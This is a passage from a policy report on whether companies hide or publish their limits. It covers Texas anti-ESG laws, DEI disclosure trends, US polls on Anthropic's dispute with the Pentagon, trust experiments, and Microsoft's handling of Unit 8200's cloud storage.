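Texas also penalised public statements. The state comptroller, its chief financial officer, kept a list of companies that boycott energy producers. *Fighting a Fossil Fuels Boycott* (Grubbs, 2023), an article from the comptroller's office, reports that his staff compiled the list by using public information, such as ESG ratings and membership of climate alliances, and then sending questionnaires to 19 companies. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was on the first list in August 2022 although it still invested in Texas energy companies. Grubbs gives its public net-zero pledges and "adversarial rhetoric"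 as two of the reasons.

That November, the comptroller's office wrote on its website that companies that left the main climate alliances would no longer meet the initial criteria for listing. *Texas may offer exit path for sanctioned financial firms* (Kerber, 2022) reported that a lawyer for several asset managers thought most big firms were unlikely to leave, because their investors took climate change seriously. BlackRock eventually withdrew from one alliance and moved its membership of another to a subsidiary. Texas took BlackRock off the list in June 2025.

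BlackRock changed its products as well as its memberships and public position. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Comptroller Glenn Hegar’s Statement Following Today’s Update to List of Financial Companies* (2025) also credits it with offering far fewer funds that exclude oil and gas, which left its customers with fewer of those choices. This makes BlackRock a poor example of a company that responded to a penalty only by going quiet.

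The direct penalty was small for BlackRock. A Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion (The Daily Texan, 2025), about 0.1% of the $8 trillion BlackRock managed. Other Texas funds also withdrew money, and other states were passing similar laws, so Texas alone probably doesn't explain the change.

#### Courts divided over speech and spending

In February 2026, a federal judge in Texas struck down Senate Bill 13, partly because it penalised "companies for all manner of protected expression concerning fossil fuels" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Texas’ Fossil Fuel Investment Boycott Ban Struck Down by Judge*, 2026). He also found the law too vague, because a ban on "limiting commercial relations" could cover anything from joining a boycott to making fewer new deals (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law*, 2026). A company that can't tell which statements are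 safe under such a law might well stop talking about climate change altogether.

In May the Fifth Circuit appeals court issued a one-sentence order letting Texas enforce the law again during the appeal. One judge added that the law "is about spending, not speech", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*. The disagreement resembles the one between the two courts in Anthropic's case. In both disputes, companies had to decide what to publish before they knew whether the Constitution protected them.

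#### Pension funds as a channel

Anti-ESG laws may also affect companies that do no business with the state. Sun, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-ESG Policy Spillovers*, studied 30 laws that restrict how public pension funds invest. They compared 2,605 companies from 2018 to 2023, excluding those based in the states that passed the laws. After a law passed, ESG scores fell by 2.5–3% of a standard deviation at companies in which the affected pension funds owned a larger share. The decline was concentrated among companies based in Republican-leaning states.

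Sun and colleagues interpret this as companies doing less on ESG. The affected funds sold shares in companies with strong ESG records and stopped pressing others to improve. The companies most exposed to these funds also became slightly more profitable, which would fit with spending less on ESG. But rating agencies base ESG scores partly on what companies disclose, so disclosing less could also lower a score. The effect is very small under either explanation.

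### Diversity statements after the federal actions of 2025

Companies changed their language on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) much faster. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. That May, the Justice Department began using the False Claims Act against companies it accused of certifying falsely. This fraud law also applies to AI suppliers.

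In 2024, 97% of S&P 500 companies' annual reports to the securities regulator contained some diversity disclosure, and 90% used "DEI" or a similar term. Among the 417 companies that filed in the first three months of 2026, the figures were 55% and 8%. These counts come from *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*, by Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy of Orrick, a law firm that advises companies on such disclosures. The Conference Board, a business research group, found the same trend earlier, with use of "DEI" down 68% from 2024 to 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

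Companies also withdrew from voluntary disclosure. The Human Rights Campaign, a gay and transgender rights group, rates companies on the policies they submit. Fox News reported that the number of Fortune 500 companies taking part fell by 65% in a year, from 377 to about 130.

Fear of penalties is better supported as an explanation here than for AI companies. The Conference Board says in *DEI in Transition* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that many companies avoided explicit DEI terms to reduce legal and reputational risks. Lawyers who advised companies told The Spokesman-Review that some executives were worried about their public disclosures (*How corporate America is backsliding on DEI*). Orrick says the importance of federal contracts influenced when and how companies changed their reports in 2025, but it gives no separate figures for contractors.

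#### Whether practice changed too

Some companies seem to have kept their programmes under new names. Of the companies that still made diversity disclosures in 2026, 75% used the word "inclusion" and 53% used "culture". Disclosures about equal pay stayed roughly constant. In 2025, only 4% of financial companies removed their diversity disclosures altogether, while 74% substantially rewrote them. But by 2026, financial companies disclosed little more than the rest of the index, so rewriting may have been a step towards removal.

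In other areas, practice changed as well. Francis's *DEI Rules That Changed Corporate Boards Are Vanishing* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that found S&P 500 companies were adding women and minority directors no faster than a decade earlier, before most of them adopted diversity policies. This suggests that companies abandoned their goals for boards. Boards that had already appointed more women and minority directors may also have felt less need to add others. Directors are also a tiny part of a company's workforce.

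The US government gave companies good reason to change their practices. In April 2026, IBM paid more than $17 million to settle allegations that it had tied executives' bonuses to demographic targets and restricted some training by race and sex. It admitted no wrongdoing. The case covered conduct since 2019, so removing diversity language from its next annual report would not have protected it. In February 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, warned the 500 largest companies that a diversity programme could be illegal whatever it was called.

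Companies probably changed their wording more than their practice. References to DEI nearly vanished in two years, faster than most companies could have dismantled everything the term described. A better test would follow individual companies and compare, for example, the share of women among new managers at those that deleted the term and those that kept it. If that share fell by two percentage points in both groups, the companies that deleted the term would look as if they were concealing their commitments. If it fell by five points at those companies and not at all at the others, they would look as if they had abandoned them.

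### What carries over to AI companies

The research on greenhushing itself is the least applicable to AI usage restrictions. A company can hide a carbon target from everyone because nobody else has to act on it, whereas customers have to know about a usage restriction to follow it. Companies that greenhush also often fear that people who care about the climate will call them hypocrites, while the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions because it took them seriously.

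The utilities in Kim and Lyon's study are a closer match for AI developers, because they played down something that a powerful audience disliked. The study supports the prediction that developers will say less about their usage limits as they depend more on customers who oppose those limits. The size of the effect cannot be applied to developers, though, because shareholders knew about a utility's voluntary emissions cuts mainly from what it reported, whereas a government buyer reads the contract.

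The Texas bond market is the most useful comparison for military contracts because it shows that a company cannot avoid a conflict by keeping quiet once a buyer demands written agreement to its terms. Five banks left the market instead of certifying that they complied, much as Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract instead of accepting "any lawful use". This finding doesn't depend on the number of companies, and it applies more strongly to usage restrictions than to climate targets because a usage restriction conflicts directly with what the buyer wants to do.

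Texas borrowers paid more after five banks left a large market, so a government that excludes one of a handful of leading AI developers could lose even more competition. Because there are so few developers, averages across thousands of companies are also a poor guide to what any one developer will do. BlackRock changed course after a direct loss that was tiny for its size, while Anthropic, which earned less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, did not change course.

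AI developers can also change their wording without changing their practice, but a deletion from a usage policy is better evidence that a commitment has been abandoned than a deletion from an annual report. When a company deletes "DEI" from its annual report, its programmes can continue exactly as before. A usage policy is part of a developer's terms with its customers, so deleting a ban permits the use for ordinary customers unless the developer still blocks it through a contract or a filter.

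Researchers could not yet repeat Kim and Lyon's study of utilities with AI developers. The study was possible only because the utilities had to certify their fuel records and faced penalties for false ones. No comparable public record shows how customers use an AI developer's models or which requests the developer turns down.

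## Whether stated limits make people trust a company more

Publishing a limit can increase trust in a company only if people learn of the limit, approve of it, and believe the company will keep it. In US polls during the Anthropic dispute, more people supported limits on military AI than opposed them, but most knew little about Anthropic, and trust in it barely changed.

A stated limit affects fewer people at each step between hearing about it and trusting the company more. Suppose 44 in 100 adults have heard about a dispute over a limit, and half of them take the company's side. If half of those 22 people believe the company will keep the limit, and half of those 11 trust it more as a result, five or six people in 100 will trust the company more. The first two shares roughly match a February poll on the Anthropic dispute, and the other two are invented. Even a popular limit can therefore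 have an effect too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

### How many people had heard of the dispute

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll that the think tank commissioned from the polling company Morning Consult. The poll surveyed 1,976 US adults on 25 February, the day before Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, while 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all".

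Awareness probably rose after President Trump attacked the company two days later, but half of the 2,000 adults surveyed in late April for Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) were not familiar with Amodei. Of the whole sample, 12% viewed him favourably and 13% unfavourably.

Claude was better known than Amodei. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of 1,690 adults picked Claude when asked which AI tools on a list they had heard of, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. This method can overstate awareness, because some people tick names they don't know. Caltech included a fictional company in a similar survey, which can show how often this happens.

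Few usage restrictions will ever get as much publicity as Anthropic's two red lines did. Hardly anyone reads usage policies, so a ban that appears only in one reaches far fewer people. Most restrictions are therefore probably too little known to increase the general public's trust in a company. Business customers may be different, since their lawyers do read the terms, but these polls did not cover them separately.

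### Which side people took

Several pollsters asked about the dispute in early March, just after the government's orders. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked a general question about military use of AI, without naming Anthropic. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, asked whether the government should be able to force companies to give it unrestricted access. Change Research described the dispute and asked voters to choose between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026).

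| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | May companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access | Restrict: 58% of Democrats, 43% of Republicans |
| ITIF | Same poll, people aware of the dispute | Is penalising Anthropic government overreach or necessary for national security? | 50% overreach, 35% necessary | Overreach: 57% of Democrats, 39% of Republicans |
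| The Economist/YouGov | 6–9 March, 1,563 adult citizens | May AI companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI tools "any way it wants"? | 44% restrict, 25% any way, 32% not sure | Not in the main results |
| Demand Progress | 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no | No: 62% of independents |
| Demand Progress | Same poll | Should it be able to force unrestricted access for analysing Americans' personal data? | 66% no | No: 76% of independents, 52% of Republicans |
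| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure | Anthropic: 78% of Democrats, 60% of independents, 14% of Republicans |

More people supported the company's side than the government's in every poll, including those whose sponsors had no obvious stake in the result. But support depended on which limit was at issue. In the Demand Progress poll, voters' opposition to forced access was 13 percentage points higher for analysing personal data than for military operations. A developer might therefore gain more approval by publishing a ban on surveillance than a general ban on military work.

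Support also depended on how pollsters described the choice. Before the president's attack, 43% of Republicans in the ITIF poll said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Two weeks later, only 14% of Republicans in the Change Research poll sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. The polls covered different groups, so the true change may have been smaller. Change Research also described Anthropic's rules to voters only as limiting military uses "to prevent misuse", which is less specific than a ban on domestic surveillance.

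The most likely reason for such a large gap is that many Republicans who liked the idea of limits sided with their party's defence secretary once the question mentioned him. If so, a public fight can make a limit more widely known while reducing approval of it among one party's supporters.

A common argument among Trump voters who commented was that a company that takes a defence contract should let the government use its technology freely. This argument had little to do with surveillance or weapons. One man compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers from using its forks with their right hand.

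Approval was highest in polls whose questions did not involve a company. In a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March, 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance. These figures measure support for the principles behind Anthropic's two red lines, not for letting the company enforce them. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reported them for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had joined a call for Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation.

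### Approving of a limit without trusting the company

In the ITIF poll, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to restrict the use of their products, even when the government objects. But when Morning Consult asked the same people whom they trusted on decisions about AI, only 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most popular institution, with 22%, and 25% did not know. Choosing another institution doesn't mean distrusting AI companies completely, but many people evidently wanted companies to set limits without considering them the best judges of AI.

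People may even approve of limits because they distrust AI companies. Someone who thinks these companies are reckless has good reason to want rules for them, including rules the companies set for themselves. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People would need outside standards less if they were confident that companies would keep their own promises.

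The party figures also suggest that approval and trust are separate. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to side with Anthropic, but less likely to trust AI companies in general. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses Morning Consult's daily surveys to calculate net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Across ten AI brands, average net trust among Democrats fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18.

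No pollster seems to have asked whether people expect Anthropic to keep its red lines. The closest evidence is a survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May that Laughlin also reports. Only 13% agreed that US AI companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", and 12% agreed that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. These figures look worse than they are, because even the most popular positive statement, about making information easier to access, got only 31%. But 30% agreed that AI companies' products had been or would be used for mass surveillance, a use that Anthropic refused to allow. That is more than twice the share who agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting harm.

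### Whether trust in Anthropic or OpenAI moved

Between April 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's net trust rose by 1.4 points and OpenAI's fell by 2.2, according to Laughlin. Seven of the ten AI brands lost trust over the year. But Anthropic's rise is too small to be sure of. Morning Consult collects at most 5,000 responses a month for each brand, and even with that many in both months, chance alone could move the measured change by about two points either way. The comparison also begins ten months before the government's orders, so something else could have caused the rise.

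In March and April 2026, 73% of adults did not know whether they trusted Anthropic or had no opinion, while 17% trusted it and 9% distrusted it. For OpenAI, 32% trusted the company and 23% distrusted it. Among people with an opinion, about 65% trusted Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon, and 58% trusted OpenAI, a modest difference.

Google's Gemini did better than both. About 72% of people with an opinion trusted it, and its net trust rose by six points over the year, the largest gain of the ten brands. In February 2025, two months before the comparison began, Google had removed its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology. This suggests that the public's trust in an AI brand depends mostly on things other than stated limits, such as how useful people find it and how well they already know the company. It does not mean that dropping limits earns trust, since few Gemini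 users can have known about the pledge.

Claude's advantage in app downloads after 27 February did not lead many more people to prefer it. YouGov (2026) asks people every day which AI tools they would consider, then which of those they prefer. Between February and July, the share choosing Claude rose by 0.8 percentage points and the share choosing ChatGPT fell by 5.9, while Gemini gained 6.8. If the boycott drove people away from ChatGPT, most of them seem to have switched to Gemini, whose maker, Google, was not involved in the dispute.

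#### Online opinion moved more

Online discussion shifted faster than opinion in surveys. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* reports scores from Pulsar, which rates how positive online conversations about a brand are from 0 to 100. Between 20 February and 4 March, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 before OpenAI's deal to 63.9 afterwards, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3.

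The gap widened by almost nine points, and more than two-thirds of that came from OpenAI's loss. OpenAI's published red lines did not protect it, apparently because many people judged the company by its decision to sign. But people who post about AI companies are not typical of the public, and the scores cover only a few days after the deal.

#### Rankings that point in different directions

Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th in a reputation survey of the 100 most visible companies in America, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic's score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI's was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, a gap that had been one point in 2024.

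This ranking is weak evidence that the refusal helped Anthropic, because most of the survey period came before the government's orders. The Harris Poll (2026), which carried out the survey, collected ratings from 13 February to 3 March, about two weeks before the orders and only five days after. People also rated only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, which excluded most of the public in Anthropic's case. The ranking mainly shows that people who already knew Anthropic thought well of it. The small partisan gap may also have grown after the president attacked the company.

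Later surveys were less favourable. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* reports that awareness of Claude rose 13 percentage points in the four months to May 2026, but its reputation score was 47.4, slightly below the average of 49.4 for 11 AI brands. Only 23.9% said Claude "aligns with my values", although Anthropic had just given up a large contract over its values. Only about a third of the 302 participants had heard of Claude, so these scores may come from roughly 100 people.

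In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". TechSpot reports that 24% trusted Amodei and 31% trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) shows that the remaining 69% did not trust Altman, so the poll seems to have had no "don't know" option. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have chosen "don't trust", which makes the comparison unfair to him. Even so, he would probably have scored above Altman if the refusal had won him wide admiration among young people.

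Distrust of the whole industry makes it harder for any one company to gain trust. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined, and that most had little or none. Anthropic might have lost trust over the same period without the dispute, in which case its 1.4-point rise would understate the benefit of refusing. The polls cannot rule this out because they have no comparison group of people who never heard about the limits.

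### Experiments on notices and certificates

Experiments can provide that comparison group. A researcher can randomly decide who sees a company's promise, so any later difference in trust between people who saw it and people who didn't comes from the promise. The most relevant experiments are about privacy notices and certification labels, and their results are mixed.

In *Do Privacy Notices Matter?*, Martin (2016) gave people short descriptions of websites, randomly varying details such as what a site did with users' information and whether the description mentioned a formal privacy notice. Mentioning a notice lowered trust in the website. People also trusted a site less if it broke ordinary expectations about privacy, even when its notice allowed what it did.

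A privacy notice might lower trust by reminding people that a website could misuse their data. Readers may also see it as legal protection for the company. A usage policy could have either effect. For example, a customer who reads that a model may not be used to track people without their consent also learns that it can be used that way.

But privacy notices mostly describe what a company will do with people's data, whereas a surveillance ban states what the company will not allow. Martin's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that publishing restrictions automatically earns trust, but it can't show that publishing them reduces trust. Her second finding applies more directly. Publishing an exception that lets an agency use a model for surveillance will not make people who object to surveillance trust the developer.

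Outside certification could help people believe a company's stated limits, because they would not have to rely on the company's word. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use the system, especially for high-stakes decisions. For *In Seal We Trust?*, Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) tested similar seals in an online experiment. The seals generally made no difference, but they raised trust among participants who trusted the issuing institution.

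The second result matters for AI companies because Americans disagree about which institutions to trust. An independent board was the top choice in the ITIF poll, with only 22%. A government certificate might reassure some customers, but people who sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon would put little trust in one about military surveillance.

People say that limits would make them trust AI more. In Morning Consult's May survey, 44% chose safety guardrails as something that would increase their trust, the highest share for any measure. Better accuracy got 40%, and endorsement by trusted brands got 13%. But people often predict their own reactions badly, and choosing "guardrails" from a list doesn't commit them to anything. In the same survey, Claude, whose maker is best known for its guardrails, scored below average on reputation.

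### When a company breaks its own rule

A published limit can also reduce trust if the company breaks it. In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) ran three experiments in which people read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report that its behaviour contradicted the statement. People saw the company as more hypocritical when the statement came before the behaviour than when it came after. Seeing the company as hypocritical made them think worse of it overall, so issuing a statement could do more harm than good.

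Companies normally publish a usage policy before the conduct it covers, which is the riskier order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a limit raises a company's trust score by 3 points if the company keeps the limit, and lowers it by 9 if people learn that the company has broken it. The company then gains on average only if the chance of being caught in a breach is below 25%. A developer that cannot see how a military customer uses its model may find that chance hard to estimate.

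In their second experiment, Wagner and colleagues varied how specific the company's statement was. When the statement came before the bad report, people saw less hypocrisy if it was abstract, such as a claim that the company respects its workers, than if it was concrete, such as its exact rules for working hours. A concrete statement reduced perceived hypocrisy more when the company was responding to the report.

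This result gives developers another reason to word their limits vaguely, besides the fear of lawsuits or of the Pentagon. If a developer has promised only "responsible" use, people who learn that an agency used its model to track protesters will find it harder to point to a broken promise. The same result suggests that a company already facing public criticism should be specific. OpenAI added more precise wording on domestic surveillance after the public backlash, which is consistent with this, although it may have had other reasons.

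However, the experiment measured the damage after a breach, not whether an abstract promise earns as much trust as a concrete one while the company keeps both. A vague promise may limit the damage if the company breaks it, but earn very little trust if the company keeps it.

In the third experiment, Wagner and colleagues found that people saw less hypocrisy if the company had prepared them for possible criticism, whether they read the statement or the report first. Anthropic's page on exceptions for government customers might have this effect, because a reader who already knows that selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence with Claude has less reason to feel deceived when a newspaper reports it.

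People can only punish hypocrisy they notice. Digiday points out that in the same week Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the company dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee their safety. Online opinion of Anthropic still improved. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon in a dramatic public fight but weakened the pledge in a long policy document. If that is typical, companies can lose less trust by breaking obscure promises than Wagner and colleagues' experiments imply, since participants in those experiments were shown the contradiction.

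### Why disclosing AI use is different

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who did not. The effect held for several kinds of work, for both individuals and organisations, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that readers expect a person to do certain work without AI, so admitting its use makes the work seem less legitimate.

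A usage restriction conveys almost the opposite kind of information. The professor who tells students that AI helped grade their essays is admitting to something they may disapprove of, while a developer that says it bans domestic surveillance is announcing a policy that most Americans in the 2026 polls supported. The same explanation could even predict a gain in trust among people who think a responsible AI company should have such a ban, but it would predict a loss for a defence official who thinks elected leaders should set the rules.

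Schilke and Reimann studied disclosures by people and organisations that used AI, whereas usage restrictions come from the companies that make it. Their result is more relevant to Anthropic's customers, who must tell people when AI has helped produce medical or legal advice and may lose some trust by doing so.

One of their findings that does apply here is that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. If the same is true of restrictions and their exceptions, a developer that secretly permits an agency to use its AI for surveillance will lose more from a leak than it would have from announcing the exception. That supports including *H*, the extra loss from a leak, in the earlier cost comparison, but the experiments don't measure how large it is for an AI company.

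### The experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have randomly varied whether people learn of an AI company's usage restrictions. The polls measure approval, and the experiments measure the effects of related kinds of disclosure. A direct test would not be difficult or expensive to run. Researchers could invent an AI company, so that nobody had an opinion of it beforehand, and randomly assign people to read one of five descriptions:

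1. The company's products and prices, with nothing about restrictions.
2. The same description, plus a general commitment to responsible AI.
3. The same description, plus a specific ban on tracking people without their consent.
4. The specific ban, plus news that the company lost a government contract because of it.
5. The specific ban, plus a yearly check by an outside auditor.

Participants would then say whether they approved of the company's rules, whether they expected it to keep them, and how much they trusted it. The difference in trust between people who read about the specific ban and people who read nothing about restrictions would directly estimate *T*, the gain in trust from publication. If trust did not rise, the other two answers would show whether participants disapproved of the rules or doubted that the company would keep them. The version with the lost contract would test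 whether people find a promise more convincing when it has cost the company revenue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation, the study would need about 390 people per group, or roughly 2,000 in total.

A second stage could test whether a breach damages trust more when the company has published a ban. Researchers would tell half of each group that a police force had used the company's model to track protesters, then compare trust in the company between people who had read about the ban and people who had never heard of any restriction. They could also tell a random subset that the current administration opposed the ban, and compare Democrats with Republicans to see whether the partisan gap in the March polls came from the limit itself or from the people fighting over it.

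Everyone in an experiment like this reads about the ban, so the result would overstate the effect of a rule on a web page that few people open. A real developer could avoid this by showing a short summary of its restrictions to a random half of new users at sign-up, then counting how many in each half were paying three months later. With 100,000 users in each half, a rise in paying customers from 10% to 10.5% would be too large to put down to chance. Companies routinely test their sign-up pages this way, so one may already have the answer and have kept it private.

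Anthropic also has data that could improve on the polls. For its Public Record series, it surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI in November and December 2025, before the dispute became public (Anthropic, 2026). If that survey asked about trust in particular companies, surveying the same people again could show whether trust in Anthropic changed more among those who had since heard about the refusal. People who follow AI news might have changed their views anyway, so this would be weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but it would cover a real company that kept a limit to its own detriment.

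## Whether outsiders can hold companies to their stated limits

Outsiders can hold a company to a published limit if evidence of a breach comes out, someone compares the evidence with the limit, and the company then faces consequences. These steps depend on journalists, employees, regulators and customers, most of whom can't see how anyone uses the product.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft went through all four steps in 2025 over its work for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported in August 2025 that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft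 and Israeli intelligence sources. Internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on the company's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives.

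#### What the terms forbade

Microsoft's published rules were less explicit than its later statements suggested. Its code of conduct for AI services, in a version dated April 2025, bans "ongoing surveillance" and "persistent tracking" of people without their valid consent. But storing audio files is an ordinary cloud service, which falls under Microsoft's general acceptable use policy. As of August 2026, that policy's list of forbidden uses does not mention surveillance, though it bans illegal uses and any use that violates "the rights of others". If the 2025 version was similar, Microsoft was interpreting a broad clause when it announced, nine days after the story appeared, that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance.

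#### What Microsoft found

Microsoft had already investigated once, after earlier media reports and employee protests. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud run by other companies.

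The recordings were on Microsoft's own servers, so these blind spots do not explain why the first review missed them. A more likely reason is that Microsoft does not read customers' files in this kind of investigation. Its business records could show that the ministry stored a huge amount of data without showing that it was phone calls. Some staff may have known more. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had told Microsoft the files were audio, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft said it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians.

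For the second review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which examined financial statements, internal documents and messages but again no customer files. On 25 September, Brad Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, concerning the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

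Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued to sell it other services, such as translation and cybersecurity. The company did not say outright that the unit had carried out mass surveillance, and nobody outside the Israeli military has confirmed what the files contained. An army spokesperson had denied that Microsoft stored or processed any data for the army, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found.

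#### Who paid

In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to earn it hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so cutting off the unit probably cost it some revenue. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* reports that a dozen of the employees who had pressed for action were fired or arrested after protests.

Microsoft's rule changed what the company sold but probably did not stop the surveillance, and Unit 8200 seems to have lost little. According to a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Lawfare reported that Israeli officials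 told local media they had backed up the data before the cut-off and that the cut-off had done no damage.

Microsoft closed the matter in early June 2026, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported. The company said in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that Covington's findings had not changed. It promised to make stricter checks before signing national security contracts and to review periodically how customers' work changes afterwards. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously.

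A month earlier, the digital rights group EFF, Amnesty International and others had asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings and to suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. The summary only partly met the first request. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that the summary does not mention staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

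#### What would have happened without a published rule

The mass surveillance story would have been news even without a Microsoft rule against it. Employee protests led Google to give up Project Maven in 2018, when it had no company-wide written limits, so public pressure can end a military contract even if the company has broken no promise.

The rule made it harder for Microsoft to defend itself. In May it had reassured the public that its terms bound the Israeli ministry like any other customer, so in August it could not easily reply that the ministry's files were not its concern. The terms also gave Microsoft grounds to suspend services, which it did 50 days after the story appeared, and let it present the decision as enforcing a contract rather than taking a side in a war.

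However, the unit had used Azure for several years despite the rule, and Microsoft found no breach in its own review until outsiders supplied the evidence. The leak therefore mattered more than the rule. Microsoft could still have enforced the ban if it had appeared only in a confidential contract, but the Guardian's readers would not have known that the company had made this commitment.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

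When OpenAI published extracts from its Pentagon contract on 28 February 2026, critics could compare the red lines it announced with the wording it had agreed to, but the public had no evidence of a breach.

| Red line announced | Contract wording published | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance | Monitoring with some constraints, and information about Americans that turns up incidentally |
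| No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No such decisions where the same rules require a person's approval | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The last two restrictions depend on rules the government writes. The main rule for weapons is a 2023 Pentagon directive. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* notes that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the directive's current text, but the contract can't control what the Pentagon considers "appropriate".

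OpenAI also argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons need a model on the device itself. The Decoder replied that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a distant server. An enemy could jam that connection, so OpenAI's argument partly holds for drones that must fight without a connection, but it doesn't rule out the use of its models in other drones. Shoker also thought the word "direct" in the red line needed clarification. She expected OpenAI to accept its models being part of an autonomous weapons system and to look for a permitted role within it.

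OpenAI's staff defended the deal. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works for OpenAI, wrote that the company meant what it said and was "not looking for loopholes". Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, argued that it was inconsistent to distrust the government's reading of OpenAI's contract but believe that Anthropic's contractual bans would have held. She was right that both companies depended on the Pentagon's good faith. But with an explicit ban, an outsider who learns of a forbidden use can recognise the breach without first deciding what the law allows.

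#### The amendment

Dario Amodei gave CBS an example of the gap in the surveillance wording. The government can legally buy commercial data about Americans, such as phone location records, and AI now makes it practical to analyse such data on a huge scale.

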